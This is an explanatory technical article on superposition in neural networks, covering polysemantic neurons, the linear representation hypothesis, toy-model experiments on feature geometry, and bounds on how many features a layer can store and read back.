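# Superposition, composition and sparse autoencoders in neural networks

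## Neurons, features and directions

Superposition occurs when a layer of a neural network stores more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the layer's activity, and the directions overlap. The superposition hypothesis is that trained networks routinely do this. Composition also saves dimensions, because a network represents a thing by combining parts or properties that it represents separately. A red car, for example, needs no direction beyond those for "red" and "car". Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations of trained networks. Researchers in this field often train sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit will match one feature. In October 2026, Cammarata's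 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed that networks are as entangled as these researchers assume, and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the field's best-known examples.

### Activation vectors and the parts of a transformer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation vector for that input. For example, a layer of three neurons might receive the numbers (2, 0.5, 1). Each neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with weights (1, −1, 0.5) gets 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and outputs 2. A second with weights (−1, 1, 0) gets −1.5 and outputs 0. A third with weights (0, 1, 1) gets 1.5 and outputs 1.5, so the activation vector is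 (2, 0, 1.5). Three numbers also define an arrow in ordinary space, so researchers speak of a layer's dimensions (three here) and of directions in its activation space. Each neuron is one coordinate of that space and has its own activation function.

Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector has no neurons, but it carries most of the information that passes between layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries as input and adds its result back to the stream. For example, if a token's stream is (0.5, −1, 2, 0.1) and a layer adds (0, 1, −0.5, 0.2), the next layer receives (0.5, 0, 1.5, 0.3). The attention part of a layer moves information from one token's stream to another's. The rest of the layer, the MLP (short for "multilayer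 perceptron"), contains the neurons and works on each token separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream must be crowded. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream, and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it.

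### Why a list of neurons is not a list of concepts

The most obvious way to interpret a network is to look at what each neuron responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the color red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout. Some real neurons come close to this. The early layers of InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, contain neurons that detect curves and apparently little else. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One well-known neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another responds to both poetry and dice. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a network consists largely of polysemantic neurons, we cannot translate a diagram of which neurons excite which others into statements about concepts.

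Chan (2024) gathered the evidence on polysemantic neurons in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Geva and colleagues had found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. When OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 percent. Chan concluded that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in image or text models of realistic size had found polysemantic ones. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still name polysemantic neurons as the first obstacle to reading a network's weights directly.

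Such numbers need careful interpretation, because a short explanation can fail when the neuron has several functions, when it has no discernible function, or when the explainer is not good enough. The usual method of looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most also has a known weakness. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

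Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on where one draws the line around a concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its effect, since in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also find some neurons that are polysemantic on any reasonable reading.

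### What counts as a feature

Researchers who stopped using the neuron as the unit of analysis replaced it with the feature. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had in mind examples such as curves, dog heads, famous people and emotions in image models, and whether a word is singular or plural and which language it belongs to in text models. They found it difficult to turn these examples into a definition, and considered three possible definitions.

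Defining a feature as any function of the input is far too broad. "Cat" and "car" would be features, but so would "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. The definition also does not account for the same few properties turning up repeatedly in separately trained models, the observation that started the discussion.

Another option is to restrict the term "feature" to concepts that people can understand. All the known examples fit this definition, but only because people found them. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, has learned a chemical regularity that helps it predict folding, people may not recognize it at first. It would be odd to say the regularity isn't a feature just because people don't recognize it yet.

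Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in every sufficiently capable vision model. For a property that so far shows up only in polysemantic neurons, the definition relies on the hope that a larger model would give it its own neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early. Nobody can check whether a property meets the definition by inspecting the network at hand, either. Much of the later theory avoids the problem. Shi and colleagues, for example, start from a list of interpretable properties such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" and ask how a layer would store their values.

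### The linear representation hypothesis

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and represents n features. Write h(x) for the activation vector on input x, and fᵢ(x) for the value of feature i on that input, which is zero when the feature is absent. The linear representation hypothesis assigns each feature a fixed vector wᵢ of m numbers, its feature direction, and states that

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₙ(x)·wₙ

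For example, suppose m is 3, the feature "is written in French" has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the feature "mentions a dog" has the direction (0, 1, 0). A text in which the French feature has the value 1 and the dog feature has the value 2 produces the vector (0.6, 2, 0.8). A later layer reads the French feature by taking the dot product of this vector and (0.6, 0, 0.8), which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The result is 0.36 + 0 + 0.64 = 1. The dog feature does not affect it because the two directions are perpendicular, so their dot product is zero.

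In the formula, only the step from feature values to activation vector is linear. The feature values themselves can be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its characters, and the network may need many layers to compute it. Whether a layer fits the formula also depends on which properties we call features.

The theoretical case for the hypothesis is that networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a neuron can detect a feature represented as a direction in a single step, while a feature in another format would need further layers to decode. Mikolov and colleagues provided empirical evidence by showing that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", although later work has questioned how general this is. Chan is more persuaded by the success of linear probes,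 which detect a property with one weighted sum of the activations, and activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to the activations. This success supports the claim that many features are linear. Shi and colleagues note that the stronger claim that every feature is linear has counterexamples in some models, but superposition does not require it.

The hypothesis also does not by itself imply superposition. If n is no larger than m, all the directions can be perpendicular, and each dot product can give one feature's value without interference from the others. If n is larger than m, at least two directions must overlap, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues used "superposition" to mean having more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues require that each feature in the set overlap with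 at least one other, and that a single readout, meaning one rule for estimating feature values from the activation vector, recover all the values to within a stated error.

### When coordinates are special

A direction need not line up with a coordinate, and whether there is reason to expect it to depends on the layer. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through weighted sums. If we rotated the stream by any angle and applied the matching rotation to all the weights that touch it, the numbers inside the model would change but its outputs would stay the same. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and in theory it makes little sense to look for the meaning of "coordinate 212".

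Neurons are different because the activation function treats each coordinate separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so a rotation would change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its coordinates. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

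In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They then trained models with a random rotation inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and the unusually large values disappeared from the stream. They think the most likely cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately, but they did not prove it. On this evidence, the special coordinates are an unnecessary by-product of training.

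### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. A layer of two neurons represents two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron stands for one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each feature alone changes the activations of both neurons, so both are polysemantic. The dot product of the two directions is still zero, so the features do not overlap and their values can be recovered exactly. For example, if the features have the values 3 and 1, the neurons' activations are (1.41, 2.83), and the dot products with the two directions are 3 and 1.

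The example requires neurons that can output negative numbers, which plain ReLU neurons can't do. The gated neurons in many recent language models can, because they multiply the activation function's output by a second weighted sum. If features are only rotated, an analyst can recover them all by finding the right rotation. Superposition is a harder problem because there are more features than dimensions, so no rotation recovers them all. Chan observes that older methods for "disentangling" representations almost always assume a small number of underlying variables, so they address only the easier case.

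Chan describes three ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the first, which includes rotation, the features are linear and few enough for each to have its own neuron, but they do not line up with the neurons. Training may stop at a solution that works well and happens to mix unrelated features, which Chan considers one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Rare features rarely occur together, so there is little pressure to give them separate neurons. Features that tend to occur together may also share a neuron because a weighted mixture of them is useful. The computation itself may also require mixing. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply two numbers x and y, and it came close to using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Its neurons respond to large x and to large y, so someone testing one number at a time would call them polysemantic,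 although the problem has only two dimensions. One could also say that the real features are x + y and x − y.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise where the representation is not linear. Researchers at the company Conjecture multiplied the activation vector of an intermediate layer of InceptionV1 by a constant, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. The network's label for one image changed from "cougar" to "fire screen". The label should not have changed if direction alone determined which features were present.

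In Chan's remaining route, a network could in principle memorize items without features by giving each one something like a binary number. With four neurons and sixteen items, item 13 would be stored as the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, and each neuron would fire for eight items that have only one binary digit in common. The known constructions often require weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to find them, and Chan regards such constructions as a conceptual possibility.

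Chan had not demonstrated any of this in a real model, and thought superposition probably caused a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see. Two years later, Shi and colleagues reported that nobody had measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network.

### Superposition in a bottleneck and among neurons

In a sequence of open problems begun in December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also distinguished bottleneck superposition, which is about storage. The network already has the features, a linear map compresses them into a smaller space, and another linear map recovers them, with no activation function in between. The main example is the residual stream, and the small vectors inside attention are another. Nanda thought that this must be happening because GPT-2 Small can tell about 50,000 possible tokens apart with a residual stream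 of only 768 dimensions. This argument is not conclusive, since 50,000 tokens make 50,000 features only if each token has its own direction. A model could also represent the tokens as combinations of fewer shared properties, which would be composition.

Neuron superposition concerns computation. There are more features than neurons directly after the activation function, so the layer must have computed new features, which were not directions before, without enough neurons to give each its own. Nanda thought it was not obvious that this would be worthwhile, because activation functions make the interference between features much worse, but it did seem to occur. He considered it the more important case for reverse engineering and the less understood one.

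One can accept either claim and reject the other. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models near full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but none among the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Cammarata's objection is also based on the behavior of neurons, so it could be entirely right about them even if the residual stream is full of overlapping directions.

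## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

Shi and colleagues take their definition of superposition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), who state its two conditions precisely in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*:

1. Interference: for each feature i in the set, wᵢ·wⱼ is not zero for at least one other feature j in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single readout estimates every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

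R² measures how much of a feature's variation the readout explains:

R²ᵢ = 1 − (average squared error in estimating fᵢ) / (variance of fᵢ)

R² is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that always outputs the feature's average. Because R² is an average over inputs, a readout can fail completely on a rare combination of features and still meet the second condition.

The definition does not require more features (n) than dimensions (m), since two overlapping directions in a plane satisfy the first condition. Shi and colleagues therefore also measure the number of recoverable features per dimension. If this ratio exceeds 1, the layer holds more recoverable features than perpendicular directions could.

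### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example in the survey has one dimension and two features. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The first has the direction +1 and the second has the direction −1, so the layer holds a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, there are four cases:

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Estimates | Total squared error |
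|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The readout is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and the layer's value is 0, as if neither were active. This happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2p² = 0.005. If the layer instead stores only the first feature and the readout always reports 0 for the second, the expected error is p = 0.05, ten times as large. Always reporting the second feature's average, 0.05, would reduce this only to 0.0475.

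Each feature has a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.0475 and an average squared error of p² = 0.0025. Its R² is therefore 1 − 0.0025/0.0475, or about 0.95, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear readout does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. At p = 0.05, this gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active and −0.45 when only the second is. Half the variance of h comes from the other feature, so R² is 0.5 for every p. Sparsity does not help, because the linear readout is wrong even when only one feature is active.

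Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, where a linear readout can recover the features to within the tolerance, from nonlinear superposition, where only a nonlinear readout can. For any tolerance below one half, the two features here can only be in nonlinear superposition. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent from the network, as Shi and colleagues point out.

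### The storage experiments

The directions in this example were chosen by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds such arrangements. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so they generated artificial data in which the input x is a list of n feature values. Each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, since some features matter more to a task than others. Floppy ears, for instance, matter a great deal to a classifier that identifies dog breeds.

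The model compresses the n values into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ. The transposed matrix Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction, so the same directions serve for storing and for reading. The list b contains one adjustable constant, or bias, for each feature. Written out for one feature, the estimate is

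x′ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where |wᵢ| is the length of the direction. The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference from other features. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the loss, which is the squared error weighted by importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model that was identical except that it had no ReLU. With 20 features of decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model gave perpendicular directions to the 5 most important features and ignored the rest, regardless of how sparse the features were. It used the biases to output the average values of the ignored features.

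The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five of them along overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, mostly in antipodal pairs, whose directions are exactly opposite, as in the example above. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. A model with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

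A model with five features and two dimensions stored more features as they became sparser. With dense features, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

### Why the ReLU makes sharing worthwhile

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference between the two models as a contest between two terms in the loss. For the linear model, with suitably simplified inputs, the loss is proportional to

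Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, an effect called feature benefit. The second sum is the penalty for interference, and it grows with any overlap between features, positive or negative.

For example, take three equally important features in two dimensions. Ignoring one adds 1 to the loss. If all three are stored along directions of length 1, 120 degrees apart, every dot product between them is −1/2 and the interference is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. Shortening the directions until their squared length is 2/3 reduces the interference to 2/3 but adds 1/3 to the first sum, so the total is again 1. Storing all three can match the loss from ignoring one, but never go below it. The same holds for any number of independent, equally important features. In a linear model, each extra dimension removes one feature's worth of error, so the loss falls in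 a straight line as m grows, as *The Persian Rug* (2024) notes in its analysis of a closely related model.

With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. If p is small enough, most inputs have no active feature or just one. Inputs with none only penalize positive biases. If feature i alone is active, with the value 1, the loss summed over the possible choices of i is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

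On these inputs, negative interference no longer adds to the loss, because the ReLU replaces it with zero. The three directions at 120 degrees, which had a loss of 1.5 in the linear model, now have a loss of exactly zero. Errors appear when several features are active together. If two of the three have the value 1, the readout for each is 0.5. If all three have the same value, their directions sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

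Positive interference is harder to remove. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative part, and a negative bias can remove the positive part, but the bias also lowers the estimate of the active feature. The model compensates by lengthening its directions. For example, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature with the value 1 comes out as 1 and its neighbors as 0, but a feature with the value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28.

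Later proofs show that the advantage is large and not limited to the ReLU. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied a version of the model that is easier to analyze. It has no biases, its features are equally important and as likely to be negative as positive, and it replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. Like the ReLU, the cube suppresses interference, since it turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001 and leaves 1 unchanged.

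They measured the gain, meaning how far the model reduces the loss compared with always outputting zero. Up to constant factors, their results are:

- With perpendicular directions, or with a linear model, the best possible gain is p·m.
- With superposition and the power q, the best possible gain is p·mᑫ, provided that p is at most about 1/mᑫ and there are more than mᑫ features.

If each feature is active on at most about one input in a thousand, the gain for a cube and ten dimensions therefore grows from the order of 10p to the order of 1,000p. For less sparse features, the upper and lower bounds do not meet, so the size of the advantage is not yet known.

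These proofs concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner constructed their solution using finite fields, and they think gradient descent, the usual training method, is unlikely to find such a structured solution. Their theorem supports the claim that sparsity and a nonlinear readout together make superposition advantageous, but it does not predict the pairs and pentagons seen in the original experiments.

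### Ignored, shared and dedicated dimensions

A feature in these models can end up with no direction, a direction that overlaps with others, or a dimension of its own. To see what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They gave the first feature an importance of 1, and varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. They compared the trained models with three solutions whose loss they could calculate. If we leave out the biases, the expected losses are:

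- I·p/3 if the model ignores the second feature
- p/3 if it ignores the first
- (1 + I)·p²/6 if it stores them in opposite directions

The factor 1/3 is the average square of a random number between 0 and 1. In the antipodal solution, errors occur only when both features are active. Each estimate is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6.

With I = 0.1, the antipodal solution is the best of the three when p is below about 0.18. When the features are equally important, it is the best for every p below 1. The loss curves of two solutions cross at the boundary, so the best solution changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and the trained models showed similarly sharp transitions. They again found distinct regions with three features and two dimensions. In that case, a model can pair the extra feature with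 one of the others in a shared dimension, or pair those two and give the extra feature its own dimension.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced many of the results, and some found complications. In a comment published with the web version of Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, again without biases. When both features are dense and important, the best solution, which the original list left out, is to give them nearly the same direction and estimate each as the average of both. If both are always active and equally important, this solution has an expected loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for each of the other three. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are gradual.

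The Redwood researchers found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a related result by Scherlis and colleagues, who used a quadratic activation function and features with an average of zero. In that model, sharing a dimension can be optimal only if a feature's average fourth power is more than three times the square of its variance. Sparse features often meet this condition. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each and otherwise 0, the ratio of the average fourth power to the squared variance is 1/p, so p has to be below 1/3. Sparsity therefore favors sharing in both models, but where sharing begins depends on the model.

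### Fractions of a dimension

Features can share dimensions in several ways. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, varying how sparse the features were. They estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared lengths of the feature directions, since the squared length is close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for an ignored one. They then divided 30 by this sum to get the number of dimensions per feature. This number fell as the features became sparser, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the models had arranged their features in antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

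To measure the share of a single feature, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is the direction wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1. For directions of length 1, the common arrangements work out as follows:

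| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.11 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 | 2/5 |

The dimensionalities in the trained models clustered at these fractions and at 3/8, which corresponds to the square antiprism, a figure with eight corners in three dimensions. In each arrangement, the dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. For example, five features in a plane have 2/5 of a dimension each, which adds up to two. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum cannot exceed m.

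The 30 dimensions split into small blocks at right angles to each other, and the features in each block formed a pair, a triangle or another simple figure. Five features in three dimensions, for example, can form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the line perpendicular to it. Each feature in the triangle then has 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair has 1/2, so none has the average share of 3/5. Features in different blocks do not interfere with each other, which limits how many errors can add up on one input. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the same model, such blocks of evenly spread features are stable end points of training.

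The regular arrangements changed when the features were not all alike. In one experiment with five features in a plane, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer than the others. The pentagon deformed as the other four directions moved into some of the rare feature's space. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed to two antipodal pairs, and the model no longer represented the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the researchers trained each model several times and kept the best result.

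Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and suspected that part of it was peculiar to their toy model. There is some evidence for this. Shi and colleagues report that features in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues tend to share one large block where the ReLU model forms several small geometric figures. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, later added that the figures are often cleaner when more features compete for space and training lasts longer.

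### Features that occur together

The experiments described so far used independent features, but many real properties occur together, such as fur and ears in photographs. Elhage and colleagues simulated this with correlated sets, whose features were always active together but had independent values. They also built anticorrelated sets, in which only one feature could be active at a time.

With two correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the models put the members of each pair at right angles. If the members had pointed in opposite directions, they would have partly canceled each other every time they occurred. With two anticorrelated pairs, the models did give the members of each pair opposite directions, because those features never occur together and so can't cancel each other.

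Three correlated pairs of features cannot all lie at right angles to one another in two dimensions. When the features were active on at most about 5 percent of inputs, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Independent features do not form such a hexagon. As the features became active more often, the pairs merged one after another. For each merged pair, the model stored only the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them. When the features were active on at least half of the inputs, the solution matched that of principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most.

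In a larger model with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular to one another, while directions from different sets overlapped. If real networks behave like this, an analyst who studies a narrow range of inputs might find hardly any superposition, even though the layer as a whole has a lot of it.

Correlations between features also make their arrangement more predictable from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten separately trained models for each type of correlation, each with 30 features in 10 dimensions. It compares two models by correlating their lists of pairwise feature overlaps. The average correlation between models was 0.17 when the features were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when they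 had a global pattern of correlations. Which features share a dimension is therefore largely a matter of chance when the features are uncorrelated.

### Circles and clusters from real text

Researchers have found arrangements of features in language models that the pairs and polygons do not explain. Related features often form clusters of similar directions, and the months of the year lie in order around a circle. Prieto and colleagues argue that correlations in the data can produce both arrangements, because interference between correlated features can be helpful.

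Two features that always have the same value can share one dimension, each with the direction 0.71. Each estimate then gets half of its value from its own feature and half from interference by the other, so both estimates are exact without a ReLU. More generally, if the data vary along only m independent directions, a linear model can recover all n features exactly, and the squared lengths of its feature directions add up to m. If a ReLU has to filter out the interference, each stored feature needs a squared length of about 1, so the total is about n. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors the linear solution.

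To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues kept the ReLU model but replaced the artificial features with words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are therefore known exactly, and their correlations come from real text. But the inputs ignore word order, and the model only has to reproduce them, so the setup is far from a language model.

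With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or personal names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, as they do in the text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August. No two months were perpendicular, yet a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98, so they were in linear superposition. The direction for "Christmas" was aligned with the months that occur near it in the text, so "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas".

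The older picture was still partly right, because the arrangement of features depends on the number of dimensions as well as on the correlations. In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues gave the model 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the model arranged the feature directions in a circle. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

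Both mechanisms can also operate on the same word. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 in real passages but near zero when each word was the only input. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the estimate of that word. When similar words appeared without it, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

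Prieto and colleagues then tested every word in a model with 800 dimensions, using a lenient recovery threshold of 0.5. They classified the 522 most frequent words as being in linear superposition and 4,073 others as being in nonlinear superposition. Even though words in real text are correlated, most of the words the model stored in superposition needed a nonlinear readout.

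## How many features fit and what it takes to read them

In word experiments by Prieto and colleagues, a layer with 800 dimensions held about 4,600 words in superposition. The maximum number of features a layer can hold depends on what we count, and Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers have called "capacity". A space can contain an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions even if nobody could read back the values of all the features stored along them. The number of values we can read back depends on the kind of readout and on whether we know the directions.

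### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of m dimensions has room for far more than m directions if they may overlap slightly. We can choose these directions at random by giving each feature a vector of m entries and tossing a coin to set each entry to +1/√m or −1/√m. Every vector then has length 1. The dot product of two of them is a sum of m small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its typical size is 1/√m. For m = 4,096, a common width for a residual stream, that is about 0.016.

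Some pairs overlap more than this. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on the probability that any two of the n vectors overlap by more than μ. It is at most

n² · exp(−mμ²/2)

With m = 4,096 and n = 100,000, the probability that any of the five billion pairs overlaps by more than 0.12 is below 1 percent. If we tolerate overlaps of up to 0.2, the same formula leaves room for 10¹⁶ directions. About 4·ln(n)/μ² dimensions are enough for n directions, so the required width grows only with the logarithm of n. Similarly, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, any n points fit into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n, with their distances almost unchanged.

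The Welch bound of 1974 limits how small the overlaps can be. For n directions of length 1, the squared dot products of all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − m)/m. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and the largest value cannot be below the average, so the largest overlap is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, which is exactly the overlap of directions 120 degrees apart. For n = 100,000 and m = 4,096, it is 0.0153, slightly less than the typical overlap of random directions. The bound never rises above 1/√m however many features we add, so it does not limit their number.

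### Reading values by optimization

Small overlaps between pairs of features do not guarantee that we can accurately read individual features from a sum. Suppose 20 features are active with the value 1, and we read another feature with a dot product. If the overlaps are about 0.016 with random signs, the error is around 0.07. In the worst case, all 20 overlaps are 0.12 with the same sign, and the error is 2.4, which is larger than the value of an active feature.

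Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2006, deals with this by using a more powerful readout. Given the directions, the readout searches for a list of feature values that fits the activation vector. If n is larger than m, infinitely many lists fit. A standard method called basis pursuit picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favors lists with many zeros.

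For example, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, if only the first feature is active and has the value 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1. Because the three directions sum to zero, we can add the same number to all three feature values without changing the activation vector, so (2, 0, 0), (1, −1, −1) and (0, −2, −2) all fit. Their absolute values sum to 2, 3 and 4, so basis pursuit correctly picks (2, 0, 0).

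No method can recover the active features if two different lists, each with k active features, produce the same vector. The difference between two such lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so no combination of 2k or fewer directions may cancel out. The usual guarantee requires a slightly stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, under which weighted sums of up to 2k directions keep roughly the length they would have if the directions were perpendicular. Random directions very probably have this property once m is on the order of k·log(n/k), and basis pursuit then recovers every combination of k features exactly.

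For k = 20 and n = 100,000, k·ln(n/k) is about 170, leaving out a constant factor. In simulations from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery began to succeed at around twice k·ln(n/k), which would be about 340 dimensions here.

### One linear map for every combination

A linear probe applies the same weights whichever features are active, so it cannot search for the set of active features. Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer with n features must be for linear probes to recover each feature's value to within ε, for every combination of k active features. They proved that a width on the order of k²·log n is enough and that a width at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with k.

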